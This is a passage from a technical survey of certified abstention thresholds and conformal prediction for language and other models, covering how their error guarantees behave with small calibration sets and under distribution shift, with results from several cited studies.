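A fixed sequence ends at the first failed test, so one unlucky early result can stop it. In the invented run, a second error among the first 80 answers would have made the first candidate fail a 5% target, and the system would have answered nothing. Starting with too strict a threshold can also end the sequence, because the system answers too few items to pass the test. Angelopoulos and colleagues drop thresholds at which the system answers fewer than 25 calibration items, but with a 5% target and δ = 0.1, any candidate with fewer than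 45 answers is certain to fail. As a compromise, they also suggest starting the sequence at several points and dividing δ by the number of starts.

Selective risk can fall as coverage rises, as the ten-answer table in the first section showed, so a permissive threshold may meet the error target when a stricter one does not. Testing a grid of thresholds with a Bonferroni correction can still find the permissive threshold, because the search continues even when other thresholds fail their tests.

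Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a grid of K thresholds set in advance, with each bound computed at δ/K to correct for testing K thresholds. Their printed algorithm omits this correction. It tries every calibration score as a threshold, computes each bound at δ, and keeps the most permissive threshold that passes, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the algorithm as printed.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

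An earlier paper, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), reduces the number of tests with a binary search. The method sorts the m calibration items by confidence score and tests the middle threshold. If the bound is below the target, it searches the more permissive thresholds next, and otherwise the stricter ones. The search takes about log₂ m steps, or 10 for 1,000 items, and each test uses δ divided by the number of steps.

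The table compares the three approaches, all with an overall δ of 0.1.

| Approach | δ per test | Error-free answers needed for 5% | Bound for 8 errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 0.1 | 45 | 6.4% |
| Binary search, 1,000 items | 0.01 | 90 | 8.5% |
| Bonferroni, 20 candidates | 0.005 | 104 | 9.0% |

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on image classifiers with δ = 0.001, a much stricter setting. On CIFAR-10, a 2% target gave 85% coverage and a 1.5% error rate on separate test images. On the harder CIFAR-100, the same target gave only 21% coverage, with a 1.9% error rate. In every experiment they report, the test error stayed below the computed bound.

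Their results also show that the safety margin shrinks with more data. On CIFAR-100, the model answered about 1,000 calibration images at the chosen threshold, and its observed risk was 1.2% for a target of 2%. On ImageNet, where they counted an answer as right if the true class was among the model's top five, one threshold passed with an observed risk of 1.8% on about 15,000 answered images.

The method returns the last threshold it tried and the bound for that threshold. This bound may be above the target, so the builder must check it. The proof also treats each tested threshold as fixed in advance, although the search chooses it based on earlier results. This does no harm if the true selective risk always rises with coverage, because a search that wrongly rejects a safe threshold then moves only to stricter ones, which are also safe. Without that condition, the published proof has a gap.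 Testing a grid of thresholds set in advance avoids this problem.

### Why strict targets can end in no answers

Some abstention is unavoidable whenever the target is below the model's overall error rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum. If a model's average error is μ and the target is α, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its inputs. This is the point at which the ideal risk-coverage curve reaches the target. For a task of marking names in text with a target of 10%, the minimum is 15.6% for a model with 72 billion parameters and an average error of 0.24. It is 35.6% for one with 3 billion parameters and an average error of 0.42.

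A safe threshold may also fail the test if the calibration set is small. Suppose a threshold has a true selective risk of 3% and the target is 5%. If the model answers 45 calibration items at that threshold, the threshold passes only if every answer is correct, which has a probability of 25%. With 200 answered items, it passes with up to 5 errors, but the probability of passing is still only 44%. If the target is 1%, no threshold can pass with fewer than 230 answered items, even if every answer is correct.

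This happened in *SHIFT-JEV*, where Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used language models to choose from listed options, such as possible topics for a news story. They fine-tuned the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models three times each, then ran a fixed sequence of Clopper–Pearson tests with δ = 0.1 on 400 calibration items from the training tasks.

At a 5% target, five of the six models abstained on every input. For four of them, no candidate threshold passed. For the fifth, the strictest candidate failed and ended the sequence, although later ones would have passed. The sixth model answered 17% of inputs from the training tasks at its chosen threshold. The models answered between about 60 and 350 calibration items at the candidate thresholds. To pass at a 5% target, a threshold can produce no errors in 60 answers and at most 11 (3.1%) in 350.

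The same procedure worked much better at a 10% target, where average coverage on inputs from the training tasks was 51% for the smaller model and 93% for the larger one. A small change in the target can therefore determine whether a system is useful. Saeed and colleagues also point out that a system with no coverage cannot exceed its error target, so a count of violations means little unless coverage is reported with it.

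A builder who gets this result can collect more labels, improve the model or its score, or accept a higher error target. Raising δ also helps, but it weakens the guarantee. If the builder raises the target or δ only after seeing the test fail, the stated failure probability no longer holds for the whole process. Using a fresh calibration set for the new test avoids this problem.

### An application to medical questions

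*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a medical system designed to address mistakes that a model repeats across sampled answers, which checking for agreement cannot detect. The system samples eight answers to each question and, if they differ, retrieves evidence and tries again. With Qwen3-8B, all eight answers agreed on the first try for 746 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but the agreed answer was wrong for 100 of them.

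When all eight sampled answers agree, the system computes a different score. It checks whether the reasons given for the answers support one another. It also retrieves evidence against the shared answer and counts how many of the eight samples still give that answer when the evidence is included. Wrong unanimous answers changed 14.0–26.5% of the time, and right ones 3.3–5.5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then use a Bonferroni correction to certify one threshold for unanimous questions and another for questions on which the samples disagreed at first. Questions on which the samples never agree get no answer. With a target of 15%, the certified rule answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an observed selective risk of 9.0%, averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

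The 15% target was loose, though. Answering every unanimous MedQA question would have met it, with an error rate of 13.4%. The system withheld many answers because there was too little calibration data to show that a more permissive threshold was safe. Coverage rose to about 90% with more calibration data from the same domain, which fits this explanation.

A looser certified threshold doesn't always let more answers through. *I-CALM* (2026) used Bonferroni-corrected Clopper–Pearson bounds to certify thresholds on the uncertainty GPT-5 mini stated for its answers to factual questions. Its prompt, which rewards the model for abstaining when unsure, often allowed a slightly higher uncertainty limit than other prompts without raising the share of accepted answers. The prompt also changed how often the model stated each level of uncertainty.

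### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of answers and guarantees how often that set contains the true one. In the common split version, the builder fits the model on one part of the data and calibrates on another.

Each possible answer gets a score that is high when the answer looks wrong, such as one minus its probability. The builder computes this score for the true answer to each of n calibration items. The cut-off is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these scores, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

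With 99 calibration items and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. When the calibration items and the new one are exchangeable, the score of the new item's true answer is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts the true answer in the set. This holds whatever the quality of the model, although a poor model produces large sets.

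### Set coverage and selective risk

One way to turn these sets into a selective predictor is to answer when the set contains exactly one option and abstain otherwise. A set coverage of 90% does not guarantee an error rate of at most 10% on the questions the predictor answers.

Suppose a system produces prediction sets for 1,000 questions. For 500 of them, the set holds several options and always includes the true answer. For the other 500, the set holds a single option, which is right 400 times. The sets contain the true answer for 900 of the 1,000 questions, which meets the 90% guarantee. But the system answers only the 500 questions with single-option sets and gets 100 of them wrong, so its selective risk is 20%. Coverage is averaged over all 1,000 questions, so the larger sets offset the errors in the single-option sets.

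If all 100 misses instead occurred in the larger sets, every answer the system gave would be right. A set coverage of 90% implies only that, on average, at most 10% of all inputs are both answered and wrong. Dividing that 10% by the share of inputs the system answers gives an upper limit on selective risk, which is 20% when it answers half of the inputs and 50% when it answers a fifth. When it answers 10% or less, every answer could be wrong.

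Saeed and colleagues tested this rule on inputs from shifted distributions and compared it with a certified threshold on the top probability, which ranks inputs in the same order. At a target of 10%, the one-option sets were wrong 24.5% of the time with the smaller model and 12.1% with the larger one. The certified thresholds gave error rates of 16.0% and 7.7%, but fewer inputs were answered. Both methods lose their guarantee under shift, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using the wrong kind of guarantee, but it shows that the choice of rule can change the error rate even when the ranking of inputs is the same.

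### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the conformal method from missed answers to other losses, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that a model fails to mark. The method has a setting λ, where a larger value is more cautious, and the loss on each item must never increase as λ grows. If no loss can exceed B and the average loss on n calibration items is R̂(λ), the method picks the smallest λ for which

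n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term assigns the next item the worst possible loss. With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the calibration losses can total at most 9. If the loss is 1 when a set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, the method is the same as split conformal prediction.

The proof compares the real choice of λ with a hypothetical one made knowing the new item's loss. The real choice, which is made assuming the new item has the largest possible loss, is at least as cautious. Since the n + 1 items are exchangeable, the new item's expected loss under the hypothetical choice is the expected average loss over all of them, which is at most α. Its expected loss under the real choice can't be higher, so it is also at most α.

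This guarantee is weaker than that of a certified threshold because it bounds only the average risk over possible calibration sets. In an experiment on marking growths in gut images, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the risk averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If these risks were normally distributed, about 45% of the splits had a measured risk above 10%, though some of the spread comes from the limited number of test images. Learn-then-Test would have limited how often the true risk exceeded 10% to a rate chosen in advance.

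Conformal risk control can directly limit the share of all inputs that a system answers wrongly. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention, so raising the threshold never increases it. Selective risk, the error rate among answered inputs, is harder to limit because the number of answered inputs also changes with the threshold, so the risk may go up or down. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail by an arbitrary amount when raising the threshold can increase the loss. They suggest replacing each loss with its largest value at the current or any higher threshold, which restores the guarantee but can make the system very cautious.

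*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps to find a condition that is easier to meet. First, a loss that only falls makes the choice of setting stable, meaning the procedure behaves almost as it would with the new item included. Second, this stability controls the risk. Other losses can therefore have a guarantee too, if someone can show that the choice is stable enough.

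### What all these guarantees assume

Every method in this section assumes a fixed model and calibration data that are exchangeable with the data in use. The binomial tests also require independent draws from the same source. If 200 calibration questions come from only 20 documents, errors may cluster by document. The 200 answers then contain less information than 200 independent answers would, and the bound on the error rate is too low. Drawing one question from each document would avoid this.

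The fixed part includes the confidence score, the prompt and the way the system samples answers. A builder who uses calibration labels to train an error predictor or choose between scores must use other labels to certify the threshold. Saeed and colleagues therefore fit the score and propose thresholds on one half of their calibration data, then test on the other half. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise calibrates the threshold for a fixed predictor and score, and treats training a model to refuse as a separate task.

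Randomly splitting one dataset into calibration and test parts makes the two exchangeable, so testing on such a split can't show whether a guarantee will hold in use. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, found that conformal intervals with a 95% target contained at least 94.6% of true values on random splits. Under severe shift, average coverage for the methods that always gave an interval was between 40% and 75%. Some conformal methods adjust for shift, but they need further assumptions about how the data have changed.

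A model update makes the threshold stale, so it removes the guarantee as well until the builder refits the threshold.

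## What a fixed threshold does when the inputs change

A certified threshold loses its guarantee when the inputs start coming from a new source, even if the model hasn't changed. The error rate may then rise a lot, a little or not at all, depending on how many of the new inputs the system answers and how often those answers are wrong.

### The selective risk of a mixture

Suppose a share q of the inputs is foreign, meaning that it comes from a source the calibration data didn't include. The system has coverage c₁ and selective risk r₁ on familiar inputs, and c₂ and r₂ on foreign ones. Its overall coverage is

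(1 − q)c₁ + q c₂

and its overall selective risk is the share of all inputs that it answers wrongly, divided by that coverage:

[(1 − q)c₁r₁ + q c₂r₂] / [(1 − q)c₁ + q c₂]

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 inputs, half are familiar and half are foreign. The system answers 400 of the familiar inputs (80%) and gets 40 of those answers wrong (10%). It answers 250 of the foreign inputs (50%) and gets 100 of those wrong (40%). In total, it makes 140 errors in 650 answers, so its selective risk is 21.5%, compared with 10% on the familiar inputs alone.

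The table keeps the same coverages and risks and changes only the share of foreign inputs.

| Foreign share of inputs | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 77% | 11.9% |
| 20% | 74% | 14.1% |
| 50% | 65% | 21.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 40.0% |

The system already abstains more often on foreign inputs than on familiar ones, but not often enough to keep the risk of the equal mixture at 15%. If the error rate on the foreign inputs it answers stayed at 40%, it could answer only 16% of foreign inputs and still meet that target.

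A fixed threshold τ keeps selective risk at or below 1 − τ in any mixture of sources if the confidence score is calibrated on each source separately. Every answer with a score of at least τ then has at least a probability τ of being right, whatever its source. Coverage may still fall, and calibration on familiar data doesn't imply calibration on unfamiliar data.

### The SQuAD study

Kamath and colleagues measured this with the SQuAD-trained BERT model introduced earlier. They believed their study to be the first of selective prediction under domain shift in language processing. (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues had already found, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), that image and text classifiers can be well calibrated on familiar data and poorly calibrated on shifted data.)

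The foreign questions came from five other datasets: NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They differ from SQuAD in their passages, which include news articles and web snippets, and in their questions, some of which require combining several facts. The model correctly answered 81% of questions on SQuAD, between 40% and 48% on four of the foreign datasets, and 18% on SearchQA.

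The model's top probability was lower on questions from outside SQuAD, but it was still too high. Among answers with a top probability of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it did not. The model was underconfident on SQuAD because training supplied one correct answer per question, while the test accepted several. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer in the test as well, the model was well calibrated on SQuAD and still overconfident elsewhere.

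Each test set contained 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one foreign dataset. The system had 2,000 labelled examples from a different foreign dataset, to represent the unfamiliar inputs that a developer can foresee. The results are averages over all 20 ways to choose the two foreign datasets.

Kamath and colleagues used these examples to train an error predictor. It is a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. Its seven inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the model's answer and the five largest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not been trained on and 1,600 foreign ones, and used another 400 of each to choose its settings.

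The table gives AURC multiplied by 100 and the largest coverage at which 80% or 90% of the answers are right.

| Confidence score | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 20.5 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, BERT also trained on the foreign examples | 19.6 | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD examples only | 19.3 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
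| Error predictor, SQuAD and foreign examples | 18.5 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Dropout average, 30 runs | 18.4 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Error predictor with dropout features | 17.3 | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Outlier detector | 24.2 | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Best possible order | 9.6 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The error predictor raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 48.2% to 56.1%. An error predictor trained on SQuAD alone reached 53.7%, so most of this gain didn't need foreign data. Averaging over dropout runs did slightly better than the standard error predictor and needed no labels, but it took 30 runs per question. The outlier detector used the same features and data to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and it did worse than the top probability. It ranked foreign questions low even when the model could answer them.

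These coverages come from thresholds chosen on the test mixture, so they measure how well the scores rank answers. The model was right on 81% of SQuAD questions without abstaining, so a developer with only SQuAD data and an 80% accuracy target would have seen no need for a threshold. Without one, the model would have been wrong about 40% of the time on the equal mixtures.

Kamath and colleagues also report where the answered questions came from at 80% accuracy. From those shares one can work out coverage and risk on each part of the mixture:

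| Confidence score | SQuAD coverage | SQuAD risk | Foreign coverage | Foreign risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 59% | 7.6% | 37% | 42.0% |
| Error predictor | 76% | 10.9% | 36% | 40.5% |

The mixture formula gives overall risks of 20.8% and 20.5% for these rows. They aren't exactly 20% because each entry is an average over 20 pairs of datasets.

Nearly all the extra answers were to SQuAD questions. The error predictor ranked foreign answers lower, which allowed a lower threshold that released more familiar answers at the same overall risk. Someone who asked only foreign questions would gain almost nothing, because about 40% of the answers would be wrong with either score, even with an average target of 80% accuracy.

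The error predictor also depends on passage length, which may not be available in other settings. Without it, the predictor's coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more possible answers, but passage length also differs greatly between the datasets, so it partly reveals which dataset a question came from. The gain might be smaller for a system whose unfamiliar inputs are about as long as its familiar ones.

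Foreign data helped most when it was similar to the test data. Examples from TriviaQA improved results on SearchQA, and vice versa, and both datasets use web snippets. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several places. When labelled examples were available from the same foreign dataset as the test questions, training BERT on them and using its top probability gave a better AURC (16.4) than the error predictor (17.9).

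Some of the answers counted as errors were acceptable. Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident errors from TriviaQA and found that 62 were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans from the reference answer. The figure for HotpotQA was 34. The true error rates on foreign questions are therefore probably lower than those in the table, although scoring rules of this kind affect every method in it.

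### Why the gain disappears with a single source

Kamath and colleagues then varied the proportion of SQuAD questions in both the error predictor's training data and the test set. The error predictor's advantage was largest for mixtures of SQuAD and other questions, and almost vanished when all or none of the questions came from SQuAD.

An invented example shows why. The middle rows use the measured accuracies at a score of 0.6.

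| Source | Top probability | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 70% |
| Familiar | 0.6 | 80% |
| Foreign | 0.6 | 45% |
| Foreign | 0.7 | 55% |

Within each source, the answer with the higher score is more likely to be right. In the mixture, the foreign answer at 0.7 ranks above both familiar answers although it is less reliable than either. Subtracting 0.3 from every foreign score would correct the order of the mixture, but when all the inputs are foreign, the subtraction leaves their order unchanged and so can't improve AURC.

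An error predictor does roughly this kind of correction, which is why it has little to add on a single source.

The old threshold is still unsafe when all the inputs are foreign. With a threshold of 0.65, the system in the example would answer the foreign question with a top probability of 0.7 and be wrong 45% of the time. If all inputs come from one new source, a new threshold fitted on labelled data from that source can fix this. In a mixture of sources, a single threshold on the top probability can't, because the top probability ranks worse answers above better ones. The developer then needs a better score or a separate threshold for each source.

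### Certified thresholds on nine changed test sets

In an October 2026 preprint, Saeed and colleagues tested whether certified thresholds hold up better. They used the fine-tuned Qwen3 models from the previous section, which choose from numbered options. They trained the models with LoRA on four tasks: news topics, film-review sentiment, yes-or-no questions and school science questions.

The nine shifted environments, or test sets, change the inputs in different ways:

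- Three bring new tasks: sorting messages from bank customers into 77 intents (Banking77), sorting financial tweets into 20 topics (Twitter-Fin), and the broad exam MMLU.
- Two keep the news task but make some topics 10 or 100 times as common as others.
- One contains requests to a virtual assistant, half of which fit none of the listed intents. "None of the above" is one of the options.
- Three alter the option lists of the training tasks by rotating the options, rewording them or adding a near-duplicate of one.

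With three fine-tuned copies of each model, this makes 27 tests per model. A test counts as a violation if more than the target share of the answers are wrong.

Saeed and colleagues compared the top probability with a learned error predictor. The simpler version uses the entropy, the top probability, the margin and the number of options. The full version adds the probability the model gives to valid option numbers and, for the smaller model, whether its choice stays the same when the options are rotated.

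Some thresholds were certified on the training tasks alone, and others on pooled data that added science questions from another dataset and a task of naming emotions in text. The two added tasks represented shifts a developer might foresee. For a 10% target, the table gives the number of violations out of 27 and the average coverage.

| Rule | Violations, 0.6B | Coverage, 0.6B | Violations, 4B | Coverage, 4B |
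|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if the conformal set has one option | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |
| Top probability, pooled data | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| Simple error predictor, pooled data | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |
| Simple error predictor, training tasks | 4 | 35.4% | 6 | 61.2% |
| Full error predictor, pooled data | 8 | 39.1% | 3 | 55.9% |
| Full error predictor, training tasks, with routing | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
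| Full error predictor, stricter of two thresholds | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |
| Error predictor with distance features | 4 | 27.5% | 9 | 63.5% |
| Distance features only | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Energy score | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

With the same pooled data and test, on the smaller model the simple error predictor had a third as many violations as the top probability. On the larger model, the error predictor had three violations and the top probability had five, at almost equal coverage. But the two scores had nearly the same AURC when averaged over the environments (0.228 and 0.229 for the smaller model, 0.096 and 0.090 for the larger).

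This agrees with the SQuAD result. Within one environment the two scores rank answers about equally well, but the error predictor's scores are more comparable across environments. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the number of options explains much of this difference, since a top probability of 0.6 may mean something different with 4 options than with 77.

The error predictors didn't outperform the top probability on every model. On Phi-4-mini, which wasn't fine-tuned, the top probability had no violations in nine tests and the simple error predictor had two. On the 4-billion Qwen3 model before fine-tuning, a threshold on the top probability let the model answer 52.6% of inputs without a violation, while no threshold on the full error predictor passed certification at 10%.

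Routing was meant to handle unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far each input lay from the system's reference data and applying the stricter of two thresholds to distant ones. One threshold was certified on the training tasks and the other on the two foreseeable shifts. Routing had little effect because the threshold certified on the shifts was rarely the stricter one. Using the stricter threshold for every input gave the lowest combined count among the rules that answered anything. But Saeed and colleagues found that rule only after looking at the results, so it needs a test on new data.

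Adding distance to the error predictor itself raised violations on the larger model from six to nine. Distance alone ranked errors barely better than chance, with an error AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. This result and the failed outlier detector in the SQuAD study are evidence against assuming that a model will answer an unfamiliar question wrongly. Models can also fail on familiar questions. MMLU questions resemble the science questions from training, and the models often got them wrong with high confidence. In simulated streams that switched to MMLU, the smaller model answered 18% of questions when using the simple error predictor with its pooled threshold, and 27% of those answers were wrong. The larger model answered 67%, and 16% of those answers were wrong.

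In a separate test, Saeed and colleagues deleted the correct option from the list, so every answer was wrong. A certified threshold on the top probability still let through about 65% of answers from both models. The full error predictor with routing let through about 60%, and its abstention rate on the larger model ranged from 14% to 72% across fine-tuning runs.

### Zero violations and zero coverage

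The last two rows of the table have the fewest violations because the model never answered under those rules. The energy score is useless here because it adds up the model's raw support for all the options. That sum measures how much probability falls on valid option numbers, not how clearly the model prefers one of them.

At a 5% target, the full error predictor with routing also had no violations on either model, but the smaller model answered none of the shifted inputs and the larger answered 1.4%. Using the top probability with pooled data, the smaller model answered 28.8% with 12 violations, and the larger answered 37.3% with 6.

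Average risks can mislead in the same way. Saeed and colleagues assign zero risk to an environment where the model answers nothing, so abstaining completely on the hardest inputs lowers the average.

Abstaining on nearly every input is sometimes correct. On Banking77 and Twitter-Fin, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's answers were wrong 30–60% of the time, so no threshold on its confidence scores would let it answer many of those inputs while keeping its error rate within a 10% target.

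Much of the difficulty on Banking77 comes from the long list of intents. The smaller model's accuracy was 81.2% when it chose among 5 intents, 62.0% with 20 and 18.6% with all 77. Its AURC with the simple error predictor rose from 0.056 to 0.193 and then 0.695. Lower accuracy raises AURC by itself, but the ranking also got worse, with normalised AURC (1 for a random order) rising from about 0.22 to 0.37 and then 0.62.

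### How much weight the counts can bear

The 27 tests for each model are not independent, because the three fine-tuned copies answer the same test items and the environments with altered option lists reuse items from the training tasks. One unlucky threshold can therefore cause several violations. Five of the six violations on the larger model with routing came from one fine-tuned copy. Saeed and colleagues therefore treat the counts as descriptive.

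Some violations may also be due to chance. The environments have between 153 and 500 test items, and the system abstains on many of them. If it answers 60 items with a true risk of 8%, there is about a one in five chance that more than 10% of those answers will be wrong.

Differences such as 4 versus 5 therefore mean little. The gap between 15 and 5 on the smaller model is better evidence, because the top probability had five violations with each fine-tuned copy, while the simple error predictor had two, two and one.

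### Graded shift in engineering data

The nine environments differ in kind, so they can't show how failure grows with the size of a shift. To study this, Lawal and colleagues arranged seven engineering datasets into three levels. At the first level, training and test data come from a random split. At the second, they overlap, but the test data lean towards one end of some variable, such as the age of concrete or the outdoor temperature at a power plant. At the third, the test data come from conditions that are rare or absent in the training data. For example, a model trained on concrete up to 28 days old must predict the strength of older concrete, and one trained on engines with one type of fault must handle engines with a new one.

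The study measures how often a 95% interval for a numerical prediction contains the true value, so its results concern set coverage rather than selective risk. The previous section gave the average coverage for random splits and for severe shift.

Under the milder shift, average set coverage was between 81% and 95% for the 12 methods, but for ten of them it was a further 5 to 10 points lower on their worst subgroup. In three of the datasets, the subgroups were bands of the shifting variable, so coverage could be much lower than average on the inputs furthest from the training data. Similarly, a threshold may keep selective risk at its target on average while errors are far more common among some of the inputs.

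Methods failed in different ways under severe shift. Models built from decision trees predict a constant beyond the range of their training data. In a dataset of simulated buildings, such models trained on designs with up to 25% glazing and then predicted the heating load at 40%. Two of them predicted 22.8 kWh/m² on average, the value they had learned at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. The tree-based models' prediction intervals contained the true value only 2–4% of the time.

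Ensembles of neural networks were better at ranking predictions by likely error than at calibration. Their intervals were generally wider where their errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 across the datasets, but only 60% of the intervals contained the true value. Someone could still use the widths to decide which predictions to check first, but a width limit chosen from the training data would accept too many bad predictions.

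Only one of the 12 methods could abstain. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, and abstains by returning no finite interval when too few of them do. Under severe shift it abstained on 85% of inputs, averaged over the datasets. On old concrete it abstained on 97%, and only 67% of its remaining intervals contained the true strength. The 67% is imprecise because it comes from about eight predictions in each of five runs, but it suggests that a very high abstention rate doesn't make the remaining answers reliable.

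Better tuning on familiar data didn't help much either. Lawal and colleagues chose each method's settings on held-out training data. Improvement on that data predicted improvement under mild shift (rank correlation 0.40) but not under severe shift (0.04).

### Video questions with frames removed

A shift can also remove information from a familiar kind of input. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model received up to 18 frames per video in one condition and 6 in the other. With each answer, it output a number between 0 and 1 as its confidence.

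| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Risk when answering every valid response | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at a threshold of 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

By the usual standard for a selective predictor, the threshold worked. The questions became harder, the system answered fewer of them, and selective risk stayed about the same. The risk estimates are rough because they come from 18 errors in 191 answers and 15 in 161, but they show no sign of a large increase.

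Ortiz is more pessimistic. He argues that the model's confidence should have fallen much further when it saw only a third as many frames, since its median stated confidence was 0.9 in both conditions. That seems too strong. Many questions about a video can be answered from a single frame. Confidence should follow the chance of being right, and removing two-thirds of the frames lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points.

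In his main example, the question is how a brown dog keeps a white dog down. With the full set of frames, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00. With 6 frames, it answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.70, so a threshold of 0.71 would have withheld that answer.

A second experiment supports him better. Ortiz used a shorter prompt and took the confidence score from the probabilities of the five answer letters. With the full set of frames, the mean top probability was 0.871 and accuracy was 82.4%, a gap of about 5 points. With 6 frames from only the first half of the video, the mean top probability was 0.861 and accuracy was 77.3%, a gap of about 9 points. The gap was similar for the second half. Confidence barely moved while accuracy fell, so a threshold on this score would protect less than the stated confidences did in the first experiment.

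## Which guarantees hold under which kind of shift

The guarantees for thresholds and conformal sets require calibration data that are exchangeable with the inputs the model sees in deployment, and a shift breaks this condition. A builder can recover a guarantee by making an assumption about the shift, for example that only the class frequencies have changed. Some of the methods below train or correct the model before deployment, but none change it afterwards.

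### When only the inputs change

Under covariate shift, the inputs are new but the labelling rule is the old one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that conformal prediction still works in this case if calibration items that resemble the new inputs count for more. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = density of x among the new inputs / density of x among the calibration inputs

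Ordinary split conformal prediction weights all calibration scores equally. The weighted version gives calibration item i a share w(x_i) / [Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)] of the total weight, where x is the new input. The remaining share belongs to the new input, whose unknown score is treated as infinite. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the cumulative share reaches 1 − α. The set of answers whose scores are at or below the cut-off contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α.

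To see why, imagine all n + 1 labelled items shuffled together. Without a shift, each item is equally likely to be the new one, but under covariate shift the chance is proportional to the item's weight. The label gives no further information about which item is new, because the labelling rule is the same for old and new inputs. The new item's score is therefore a random draw from the weighted scores, and it exceeds their 1 − α quantile with probability at most α.

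Suppose a calibration set has 80 short questions and 20 long ones, and 80% of the questions in use are long. Short questions get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and long ones 0.8/0.2 = 4. The 20 long questions now carry 80% of the calibration weight, so the cut-off depends mostly on them. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Here it is 100²/325, or about 31. The 100 weighted items are roughly as informative as 31 unweighted ones.

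Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a shifted test set by sampling some inputs more often than others, so they knew the exact weights. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it, averaged over 5,000 random splits. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits because the effective sample was smaller.

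In practice, a builder has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones, which requires no labels for the new inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input x a probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p).

A certified threshold needs a different procedure, because the Clopper–Pearson test counts whole errors. The builder can keep each calibration item with a probability proportional to its weight and discard the rest. The kept items are distributed like the new inputs, so the usual test applies to them. In the example, the builder keeps every long question and about one in 16 short questions, which leaves about 25 items. Certifying a 5% target with δ = 0.1 takes at least 45 error-free answers, so the original calibration set would need about 180 items even for a system that never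 abstained or made a mistake.

### What extreme weights do

A new input's weight is placed at an infinite score. If that weight is large enough, the finite scores hold less than 1 − α of the total weight, and the prediction set contains every possible answer, which amounts to abstention. With a 90% target and a total calibration weight of 100, this happens to any input with a weight above 11.1.

Under the milder shift in Lawal and colleagues' engineering study, the one abstaining method abstained more often when the effective sample size was small. It abstained on 76% of inputs for a yacht dataset with an effective sample size of 7, and on 54% for a building dataset with an effective sample size of 12. For the four datasets with effective sample sizes above 120, it abstained on at most 1%.

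The method needed more calibration data resembling the new inputs. On six datasets where Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact weights, it abstained on 28% of inputs with those weights and 26% with estimated ones, so better estimates alone would not have restored the missing answers.

If the new inputs include a region with no calibration data, no finite weight can correct for it. On the five datasets where Lawal and colleagues tested entirely outside the training range, the method abstained on 98% of inputs.

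A change in the labelling rule is more dangerous, because the inputs may look normal. When Lawal and colleagues moved from engines with one type of fault to engines that could have another, the method still answered 63% of the time. Its intervals contained the true value in 97% of those cases. The theorem didn't guarantee this coverage, because reweighting inputs can't correct for a changed relation between inputs and labels.

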